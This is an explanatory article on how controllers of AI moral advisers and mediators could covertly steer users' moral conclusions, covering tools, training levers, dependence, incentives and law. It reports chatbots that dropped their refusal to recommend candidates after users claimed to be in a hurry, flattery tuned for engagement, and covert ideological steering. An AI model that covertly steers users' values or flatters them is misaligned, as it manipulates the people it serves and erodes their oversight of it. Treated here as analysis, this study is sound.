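# Deliberate capture of AI-assisted moral deliberation by those who control it

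## What AI-assisted moral deliberation is and what counts as capturing it

AI-assisted moral deliberation is reasoning about moral questions, alone or with others, with the help of artificial intelligence. The questions may be private, such as whether to eat meat, or public, such as immigration or the voting age. Current tools mostly run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Every tool has at least one controller, meaning anyone who can change its output: the developer, the owner, the body that deploys it, or a government that can compel them. Capture is the deliberate use of that control to move users' moral conclusions towards the controller's ends in a way the users have not knowingly accepted.

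### The tools

A moral adviser helps one person reason about a moral question. General chatbots already do this, though nobody designed them to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes a chatbot acting as moral arbiter over spending, dating and careers. Users asked it whether they were doing the right thing and often adopted its moral vocabulary as their own standard.

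*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful adviser, a prototype named CONSIDER that researchers at Oxford built for people who want to face a view they strongly oppose. The user picks a topic, such as abortion or war, and narrows it to a concrete question. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to confirm or amend. A second agent uses the summary to write an opposing profile with core values and non-negotiable commitments. The designers fix this profile before the argument starts because a model that improvises its opposition tends to drift towards the user's own wording. A third agent argues from the profile, and the session ends with an analysis of where the two sides agreed, where they differed and how open the user was to counterarguments.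 The aim is to clarify the user's values, so a session can succeed even if the user's opinion stays the same. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but nobody has yet tested whether it does what its designers hope.

An AI mediator summarises the views of a group's members or drafts statements for them to agree on. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement from the members' written opinions and revises it in response to their criticisms. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 participants. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and they often changed their views afterwards, converging on a shared position.

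The UK government uses the same ability for a more modest task. It built a tool for its departments, called Consult, that sorts replies to public consultations into themes. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in about two hours, for £240, and experts then needed 22 hours to check the results. Its results matched those of at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favors the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. On the F1 score, a fairer measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

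If the 22 hours are total working time, the experts spent less than two seconds per response and can hardly have reread everything. In an earlier trial on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response. The sorting can affect policy. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government's own description of the tool, calls the ranking of themes the key driver of policy recommendations. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) announces a full rollout across departments for 2027.

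A delegate goes further and deliberates in a person's place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where each user has an agent that interviews them and keeps a written memory of what it learns. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The platform combines all the rankings to choose a single winning statement. The user need not be present, or even know that the debate is taking place, but can edit everything later, and a weekly email points to the action most likely to misrepresent them. The platform is still small, with 159 agents and 140 deliberations by late May 2026.

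### How a model's answers take shape

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In doing so, the model also picks up the facts, assumptions and moral attitudes common in that text. The result is a base model, and many separate products can run on it.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings so that some kinds of answer become more likely than others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this for the Habermas Machine. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on statements that participants had rated highly, and another on participants' rankings, so that the second could predict which statements each person would like. Developers can also train a model towards written principles. *Claude's Constitution*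 (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and says that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the models' behaviour. Whoever chooses the examples, the raters or the principles decides what counts as a good answer.

After training, a controller can still change a model's answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. This takes very little time and no further training. CONSIDER consists entirely of such prompts on top of Llama-3, a base model from Meta. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that prompts give little control over a model's deeper tendencies, so an adviser built this way can carry over leanings that its designers never chose.

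The last influence is whatever else enters the model's input along with the user's question. Many products use retrieval, which means they search the web or a private archive and give the model the documents they find. Whoever selects the archive strongly influences which facts come up. CONSIDER has no retrieval, so it cannot check factual claims. Habermolt's agents draw on a stored memory of the user, and an error there would affect every debate the agent joins.

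Different parties usually hold these levers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few organisations can train one, while almost anyone can write a system prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives OpenAI's instructions priority over those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's instructions priority over the user's. Several parties can therefore control the same moral adviser, and the user cannot tell from the text on the screen which of them is responsible for a given step in the argument.

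### Why better reflection looks good on every moral view

The case for building such tools does not depend on any one morality. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) imagine Flora, who cannot decide what to order for lunch after her friends have argued about animals and the climate. She could go wrong by her own standards in several ways. She might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian but order the roast beef anyway. She might misjudge the case, for instance by wrongly believing local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or some of her deepest values might be mistaken. People with nearly any values can recognise failings like these in themselves and want help with them.

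*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, adds three ways a capable AI system could help with moral thought. It could help people imagine the realistic consequences of a moral principle, forecast which methods of deliberation will go badly wrong, and identify the factual causes of moral disagreement.

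People who are confident in a moral view should expect careful reflection to bring others round to it, since they think the reasons favour it, and people who suspect their view is wrong should want reflection because it is their best chance of finding the error. A utilitarian and a devout Catholic can therefore both support better tools for moral reflection, even if they disagree completely about where those tools will lead. Forethought suggests that people may invest more readily in a powerful new method of inquiry while they expect it to support what they already believe, and may turn against it once they learn that it doesn't. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing as a guest of Forethought, wants society to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, rather than lock in present values.

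All of this assumes that nobody has rigged the reflection. The confident believer expects her view to gain from reflection because she expects the outcome to depend on reasons. If a controller decides the outcome instead, her view gains only where the controller happens to share it. The doubter is in a worse position, since she wants her errors corrected and may instead acquire new ones that feel like corrections. O'Neill and colleagues point out that people with an agenda who build such an assistant have reason to design it to nudge users' choices, or even their core moral views.

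### The conditions for capture

Capture requires control, intent, effect and the absence of knowing acceptance. A newspaper columnist who sways a million readers has not captured their deliberation, because the columnist does not control the tool they deliberate with. Intent means that the controller acts in order to shift moral conclusions in a direction that serves its ends, which may be profit, office or a cause. Effect means that the conclusions do shift; if they don't, the controller has only attempted capture. With a tool like Consult, the conclusions at stake are mainly those of officials, who form their picture of public opinion from the themes it produces, although the members of the public who wrote in have the most to lose.

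Users knowingly accept a tool's influence only if they understand that it pushes in a certain direction and have had a real chance to refuse it; ticking a box is not enough. They can seldom discover that push for themselves. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever adequately confirm that an assistant is serving the user's own values, given how complex and opaque such systems are. Capture does not require lying, because a controller can steer (shift conclusions in a chosen direction) just by choosing which true considerations to present first and which to leave out.

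Capture is deliberate, so unintended bias does not count as capture. Low and colleagues found that opinions Habermolt's agents wrote from memory alone resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. They suspect that the model's own leanings on a topic were displacing what the agent knew about its user, though they could not establish the cause from their data. Nobody seems to have intended this result. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the wider pattern, in which people take a model's output for neutral information and adopt values that come from its training and from corporate design decisions. Such bias may do as much harm as capture, but it needs a different remedy, since a developer with no stake in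 a bias has little reason to hide it. However, a controller that discovers a bias and keeps it because it likes the direction has begun to use its control deliberately.

Tuning a chatbot to keep people talking is similar to capture. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) lists, among the risks to users, responses aimed at keeping them engaged rather than at serving their interests. Such a chatbot may flatter a user into a worse moral opinion, but its owner wants the user's time and does not care what the user concludes. This is exploitation, and it becomes capture only if the owner also wants the user to reach a particular conclusion.

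Open advocacy fails on a different condition. If a campaign group builds a chatbot under its own name to argue against factory farming, users know what they are getting. An AI that pursues its own aims is also a separate problem. Forethought distinguishes what developers can do with an AI's knowledge for their goals from what AIs can do with it for their own, and capture concerns the first. A misaligned model might mislead its users just as badly, but it would also be misleading its controller.

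Capture is hardest to distinguish from the value choices that no developer can avoid. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that value-laden decisions determine what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe". Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call a version of this the goal problem: a tool that pulls people towards the middle, one that looks for common ground and one that sharpens disagreement each embody a different idea of good deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar criticism of AI mediators, that their optimisation targets, training data and methods of aggregation each encode a view of what deliberation is for. A tool that lists options must also put them in some order, and that order affects how people reason.

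If every such choice counted as capture, the term would apply to all tools, so the definition has to depend on why the controller made the choice. A useful test is whether the controller would have made the same choice if it had moved users' conclusions in the opposite direction. For example, a designer who puts the strongest objection first because people read beginnings most carefully would do so whichever side it helped, but one who does so only when the objection hurts the side they oppose is steering users.

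### Hard cases

A church might build an AI adviser that answers moral questions from the church's doctrine, and disclose this on the opening screen. The church controls the adviser, intends to shape users' conclusions and probably succeeds. This is not capture, because the users have knowingly accepted it, and many came for that reason. Their acceptance extends only to what the church disclosed, so it would not cover tuning the adviser to favour one faction in an internal dispute or one party at an election. Pupils given the same adviser in a state school, without choosing it, would not have accepted its influence.

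A model that the law binds to official values is harder to classify, because the law is public. Citizens may know that every licensed chatbot must uphold the state's values. But knowing acceptance also requires a chance to refuse, which people with no lawful alternative don't have. Official values also tend to be broadly worded, so citizens have to guess which arguments the model omits on a particular question. When citizens have no lawful alternative and can't tell what the model omits, the case counts as capture even though the state has announced it. A precisely worded law that citizens can contest and that leaves other tools available is closer to open advocacy.

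Companies that publish their models' principles fall somewhere in between. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but admits that its models do not yet fully match the published document. The promise does not cover every product that other firms build on those models, and OpenAI lets those firms steer even the point of view from which a model answers, within safety limits. Published principles can also be too vague to predict what a model will do. Anthropic asks its models to act "according to good values", among other priorities, and a reader could not tell from that phrase alone how a model will handle an argument about euthanasia. Published principles support knowing acceptance only to the extent that an informed reader could use them to predict which way the tool leans. A company does not capture its users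 by following such principles, though many users will never have read them, but it does capture them if it publishes one set of principles and trains its models towards another.

Suppose an owner sincerely believes that his model leans the wrong way on some moral question and orders his engineers to correct it. He may be right: Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite documented political and moral biases in language models, and methods for measuring them. His sincerity does not settle whether the correction is capture, since most people who want to change others' moral views are sincere. The correction is ordinary maintenance if he announces it, explains the standard he is correcting towards, and also corrects the biases that favour his own side. It is capture if he makes it silently and only where the model disagrees with him, even if his users end up with truer beliefs.

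## How reliance on a moral adviser gives power to whoever controls it

An owner who secretly adjusts a model's moral leanings gains power only over the people who rely on its advice. Most of them will have come to rely on it gradually, for reasons unrelated to the owner.

### Relying on what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something on someone else's word. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless. The patient has no evidence of her own about the lump, but she has good reason to think that the doctor has good reason for saying so. She would probably do worse if she insisted on thinking for herself. Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

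Depending on an expert in this way is not a fault, but a patient who cannot judge a lump has to judge the doctor instead, by training, record and standing among other doctors. Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that this is much harder when the expertise is moral. Anyone can check a forecast against the weather without knowing any meteorology, and a second mathematician can check a proof line by line. But no later event shows whether abortion is wrong, so people can check a moral adviser only against moral judgements they already hold, which may be the ones in doubt. McGrath's earlier *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) starts from the observation that holding a moral view purely because somebody else does seems odd, while accepting the distance to the sun on authority does not. The difficulty of identifying moral experts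 may partly explain this.

Events can test only some parts of a piece of advice, as a case from the 2026 elections shows. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who wanted to use her vote for mayor to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced and Pratt lost, so Taylor could see afterwards how real the danger had been. She could not learn from any result whether stopping Pratt should have mattered more than the differences between Bass and Raman.

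Users get somewhat more feedback on private advice. If an adviser recommends frankness with a friend and the friendship ends, the user learns something about the consequences, though she still has to judge whether honesty was worth losing the friend. Users can also look up factual premises, ask for reasons and weigh them, or swap the parties in a dispute and see whether the answer changes. These tests can help them catch false premises and crude double standards, but they are much less likely to notice when an adviser gives sound reasons for one side and leaves out equally sound reasons for the other.

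The judgement that slavery is wrong, which hardly anyone now disputes, is a moral judgement that people reached through long argument. It can be cited as a case of time settling a moral question, but if people had reached it with the help of a single adviser, the adviser's agreement with them would prove nothing.

Users will naturally test a moral adviser on questions where they feel sure of the answer, so whoever controls it can leave those answers alone and push only where users are undecided. Personalisation makes the test easier to pass. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports an audit in which 160 users asked ChatGPT the same political questions through their own accounts. With the memory of past conversations switched on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The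 shift is small, and nothing suggests that anyone intended it to favour a cause, but it makes the adviser look slightly more trustworthy to each user, who can judge it only against the answers they already feel sure of.

### Dependence as power

The sociologist Richard Emerson linked dependence to power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and held that it equals B's dependence on A:

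P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson gave no units, so the rule can only be used to compare situations, not to measure them. Under this rule, A can gain power without doing anything if B's alternatives get worse.

In the case of a moral adviser, A is the controller and B is the user. The user may want to get an answer, save time, be reassured or be given permission, and wants this more when the decision is urgent or too embarrassing to discuss with anyone else. The alternatives include friends, clergy, newspapers, rival chatbots and the user's own judgement. The user's own judgement is the most important of these, because it is always available and because heavy use of the adviser may weaken it.

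Controllers depend on users too, for income and data, but a company with hundreds of millions of users hardly depends on any one of them. Emerson described four ways a weaker party can restore the balance. It can want less of what the stronger party provides, find other sources of it, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has to deal with them as a group. A lone chatbot user can realistically manage only the first two. Joint bargaining needs a consumer body, a large employer or a government acting for many users.

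### From convenience to dependence

People start using these tools to save time. The New Republic describes Robert Siebelink, a Californian whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude, asked which candidates fitted his values, narrowed the governor's race to two and finished the whole ballot in half an hour. A man in Baltimore needed one hour with Claude, after spending about 20 hours researching his previous ballot. A good voter guide might have served either man nearly as well, and people need not come to rely on a chatbot when an alternative is almost as quick. Discomfort also holds people back. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults in April, 63% said they were not comfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

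Habitual use of one adviser makes the alternatives less attractive. Adam Johnson of West Virginia, interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), already used ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting before he spent hours going through his ballot with it. Because it had succeeded at tasks he could check, he had some reason to trust it on questions he couldn't. ChatGPT also draws on earlier conversations, so a rival service starts with much less information about the user. Letting people take that history with them, or delete it, would keep switching easy.

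Chatbots could interrupt users' habit of relying on them for advice if they consistently refused to give it. A reporter for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which typically included a claim that the user was in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini listed candidates to match the user's stated politics.

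People reasonably check an adviser less once they have found it reliable. The best-known figure for how often people skip checking is poorly supported. The US Federal Trade Commission claims that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, but The New Republic traced the claim to a Forbes article about research that Anthropic had published on its own users. If that research relied on chat records, it would have missed everyone who checked the answer elsewhere.

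Noticing a factual error can make users cautious again. In October 2026, researchers working for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, NPR reports. A voter who turns up on the wrong day soon discovers the mistake. Errors in moral advice are rarely so visible, so users would need a routine for checking it even when they haven't noticed an error. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University recommends asking several models the same question, comparing the answers and asking about any differences.

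People who check a moral adviser's answers less also get less practice in moral reasoning. Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people acquire moral skill through practice, so technology that takes over the practice may leave them without the skill. The evidence so far is from other skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either a plain chatbot for mathematics practice, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the later loss.

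Experienced professionals may lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some examinations. Doctors working without AI found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the drop. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, though self-reports cannot show which caused which.

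Using AI does not always make people less capable. Macdonald (2026) reports that a chatbot that told voters where parties stood improved their understanding by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on others, with little effect on party preference or voting intention. But the chatbot's task was to inform, and knowing where parties stand is different from being able to weigh their positions.

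Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to use a moral adviser for months and then tested how well they reasoned about moral questions without it. Such a study would also face McGrath's problem, because there is no agreed set of correct moral answers. Researchers could still measure parts of the skill, such as whether people apply a principle consistently, notice relevant facts or can state an opponent's case fairly. Until someone does, the worry about moral deskilling is reasonable but rests on analogy. If the mathematics result carries over, an adviser that questions its users will damage their reasoning less than one that gives them verdicts.

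Dependence becomes hardest to reverse once institutions plan around a tool. A government department that uses AI to sort consultation replies, as British departments are beginning to, may shorten its timetables and move the staff who used to read the replies. A few years later, an official who distrusted the results might have nobody to ask for a second reading. Even citizens who have never used a chatbot would then be exposed to whoever controls the tool, and having other sources of advice themselves would not help them. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, examines journalism, content moderation and polling, and warns of "epistemic capture or lock-in" as AI systems increasingly shape what becomes public knowledge. Departments can guard against this by reading a random sample of replies by hand in every consultation, which also keeps some staff in practice, and by signing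 contracts that let them change supplier.

### How many people already rely on chatbots

According to Pew Research Center figures in States United's *AI and Elections*, about half of US adults used chatbots for any purpose in 2026, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily.

Personal advice is a small share of AI use, but it still amounts to a large number of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. With about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, that would be around 340 million a week. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal. Neither study counts moral questions separately. Some of these conversations raise no moral question, while a request for help with a work email may involve one.

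The figures on voting advice are better, because researchers watched the US midterms of November 2026 closely. The surveys disagree, mostly because they asked different questions. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, in which 8% said they used chatbots for information about the elections. Four in ten of those users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

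A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center researchers found that 40% of respondents had used AI for at least one election-related task, up from 28%, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية*. The share who had used chatbots to learn about candidates rose from 14% to 25% in two weeks. Only about 22% had much confidence in AI to give neutral information about candidates. People evidently use these tools without trusting them much. This should limit a controller's power, though a user in a hurry may act on advice she only half trusts.

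Regular chatbot users turn to AI for voting advice more than the general public does. In an October experiment by Yale researchers, 36% of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ*. When users asked for a choice without describing their own views, only Grok, from Elon Musk's company, recommended anyone with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After users shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

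The Princeton audit, reported on the CITP Blog, seems to contradict this. Just before the election, it found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions seeking voting advice. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. The Princeton team sent single, fixed questions, while the Yale participants talked with the chatbot as they normally would, answered its questions and asked again. Audits that use single questions may therefore miss much of the advice people receive. The Yale team also noted that which questions a model asks affects what users disclose about themselves, and therefore what it recommends.

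Most voters still have sources other than chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots and 68% from news articles. By Emerson's rule, then, few American voters now depend heavily on a chatbot.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, points out that power that barely affects each individual may still be considerable over the group. In an election with a million voters who behaved like the adults in the Pew survey, about 32,000 would want a chatbot's suggestion on how to vote. If they all used one model, and its controller could switch one in twenty of them from one leading candidate to the other, 1,600 votes would change sides and the margin would move by 3,200, or 0.32 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race, and in reality voters use several models.

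### Shaping what people want, and power held in reserve

Emerson measures A's power over B by how much of B's resistance A can overcome, but a user whose moral conclusions have shifted during a conversation may feel nothing to resist. Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) covers this case. Political scientists had already studied who wins open disputes, and who keeps awkward issues off the agenda so that no dispute begins. Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful shape what other people want, so that those people have no grievance to raise. A moral adviser is unusually well placed to do this because users consult it to find out what they ought to want.

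The standard objection to Lukes is that an observer cannot know what people would have wanted if nobody had influenced them, since everyone's values are influenced by something. The definition of capture avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on whether users knowingly accepted the push, which can be judged without a theory of their real interests. But Lukes's point implies that users would be content if capture succeeded, so an absence of complaints would show very little.

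A controller can also shape people's wants by keeping them as they are. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses Claire, who grew up in a racist community and later learns that science does not support what it taught her. She is free to change her mind, but this becomes harder because a propagandist can use AI to target her with racist material, and online she may hear only voices she already agrees with. A controller who is happy with prevailing opinion therefore needs only an adviser that seldom raises doubts that might unsettle it.

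Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he ever does. A kind master may never interfere with his slave, but the slave still lives by the master's permission. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so on his account an owner who could change a country's main moral adviser overnight, and who answered to nobody, would wrong its users even if he never changed it. This would not yet be capture, which requires both intent and effect.

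Critics of this view, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that an unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it is likely to be used. If they are right, a company with good commercial reasons to stay neutral does its users little harm. The comparison with slavery also looks strained when users can close the window and ask someone else. That objection is fair while they really have someone else to ask, but it weakens as they become more dependent. Someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer will want to know a controller's motives before demanding outside checks, while a follower of Pettit will want the checks regardless of motive.

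Lazar offers three measures that are useful on either view: how strongly each person is affected, how wide a range of their choices is affected, and how many people are under one party's power. Voting advice has a narrow scope, but an adviser on family, work, money and politics influences choices across most of a person's life. Whoever controls such an adviser would therefore hold considerable power even if each effect were slight.

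### Clergy, newspapers and experts

People have always taken moral guidance from others, such as priests, editors and professors, and an obvious objection is that chatbots merely add to their number. Much of this objection is right. Hardwig's argument shows that nobody could manage without relying on others, and older advisers were no easier to check on purely moral matters. Central control and privacy are not new either, since one church may instruct many millions of believers and confession is as private as any chat.

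The combination of a single controller, private conversations and immediate changes is new. A bishop who wants to change the advice given on a moral question has to work through thousands of priests, who may argue, leak the instruction or quietly ignore it. A newspaper owner can change the editorial position in a day, but all readers and rival editors see the same page. The controller of a chatbot can change its answers for every user at once. Each user sees only her own conversation, and because answers vary between users and between attempts, she can't tell from an odd reply that anything has changed.

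Some differences favour the chatbot. A user can ask it for the best case against its own advice, which few people ask of a priest, and she can consult a competing chatbot within seconds.

The Princeton team's repeat audit after the midterms showed how little a single user can see. The team ran it between 11 and 14 November with 167 users and published the results in CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Before the election, 78% of answers to voting-advice questions cited Democracy Works, the official voting-information source OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. Answers that named a better match for the user's priorities rose from 2 of 576 to 34 of 616, and most of them favoured Democrats.

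There may be an innocent explanation. The researchers had put their questions into the past tense, and OpenAI had little reason to keep directing people to voting information once voting was over. The results don't show that anyone was steering users. But the researchers had to use well over a hundred accounts and ask the same questions twice to find out that the answers had changed.

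## Why governments, firms and movements would steer moral deliberation

A controller gains from steering when the value of the shift, multiplied by the number of users it reaches, exceeds the cost of making the change plus the penalty the controller can expect if someone finds out:

v × n > c + (p × L)

Here v is the average value to the controller of the shift in one user's conclusions, n is the number of users, c is the cost of the change, p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss that exposure would bring. The value need not be financial, since an owner with strong convictions may care a great deal about changing people's minds even if he never earns anything from it.

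The cost of older methods of persuasion grows with the audience. A campaign that wants to knock on twice as many doors needs about twice as many canvassers. The controller of a chatbot pays to steer it only once, however many people use it, and the cost is small. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to turn one of OpenAI's models into RightWingGPT, a demonstration chatbot with conservative opinions.

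AI also reduces the number of people who have to agree to help. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar argues that the need for willing helpers limits how extreme a project can be, and she expects that limit to disappear once AI systems do the work. She is talking about power in general and future systems, but changing a system prompt already requires very few helpers.

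As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 million users, changing its AI to steer them costs $100,000, and there is a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost $1 billion. The total expected cost is $50.1 million, so steering is profitable if shifting the average user is worth more than about 50 cents. If the chance of exposure drops to 1%, the threshold drops to about 10 cents. In both cases, nearly all of the expected cost comes from the risk of exposure.

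AI can both raise and lower that penalty. Private, varying conversations make steering harder to notice, but a tool with more users has more people who might notice, and a large firm has more to lose if caught. Bigger shifts in people's views benefit the controller more but are easier to spot, so a calculating controller would prefer small ones. The crude cases reported in newspapers are therefore weak evidence of how common careful steering is.

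A government can also punish a firm for not altering its model. A firm that wants nothing from its users may then steer them just to avoid punishment.

### Governments

Citizens who think their government is legitimate obey it more willingly and are less likely to organise against it, so any government would gain from some influence over how its citizens reason about right and wrong. This is an inference from governments' interests, but it is documented that both authoritarian and non-authoritarian governments have written rules for chatbots. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* examines AI legislation on matters such as political speech and hate speech in Brazil, China, the European Union, India, South Korea and the United States.

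China has the most explicit rule. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures that require generative AI services open to the Chinese public to uphold core socialist values. The official list of these twelve values includes patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom and equality. The measures forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

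A technical standard of February 2024 required developers to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. Developers also had to keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. The second requirement matters more for moral deliberation. Curious users would go elsewhere if a chatbot refused every sensitive question, but one that answers can give them an officially acceptable account. The standard doesn't state that purpose, but developers fail the test if their model refuses too many of the questions it should answer.

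The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren explained in *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011) why such a state might also want its citizens to deliberate. In 2005, officials in Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province, asked a random sample of residents to discuss and rank 30 proposed infrastructure projects, then largely followed the ranking. He and Warren argue that forums like this can strengthen rulers by drawing critics into official channels, helping officials learn what people want, protecting officials from suspicions of corruption and letting them share the blame for hard choices. Residents gain influence over roads and sewers but not over who governs. He and Warren left open whether such practices would stabilise authoritarian rule or slowly lead to democracy.

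They wrote before language models existed, but their argument suggests that a ruler would want an AI mediator to keep the discussion honest while the ruler controls which topics are open. A mediator that falsified residents' views about sewers would deprive officials of the information they held the forum to get. Citizens who found their views on sewers accurately summarised would have good reason to trust the tool, and might not notice that it never raised larger questions.

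Elected governments have also objected when chatbots criticise them. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said the answer broke Indian law. Within days the government advised platforms to get its permission before releasing under-tested models, a demand it dropped two weeks later. The timing suggests that the answer prompted the advice, though the government said its concerns were unreliable technology and election integrity.

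### Neutrality rules in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and a vendor can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The wording resembles a rule against capture because it restricts hidden judgements more than open ones, but the order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the president's opponents. The order applies only to federal purchases, though a developer that runs all its products on one base model may find it cheaper to change that model for everyone.

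A second proposal reaches well beyond federal purchasing. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to a law firm blog post, Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft argues that AI companies market their systems as tools that pursue the user's objectives as accurately as the technology allows. Users reasonably believe this, so a company that secretly steers its system towards a different objective misleads them, which the FTC Act forbids. Honest errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

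The draft also targets state law. An earlier executive order had told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that alter "truthful outputs", and the draft uses Colorado's AI law as its main example. In the FTC's view, a developer that adjusts its model to avoid discriminatory results in hiring or lending, and does not tell users, could be deceiving them even if state law required the adjustment. The federal government could therefore see ideological distortion in an adjustment that a state sees as a civil rights safeguard.

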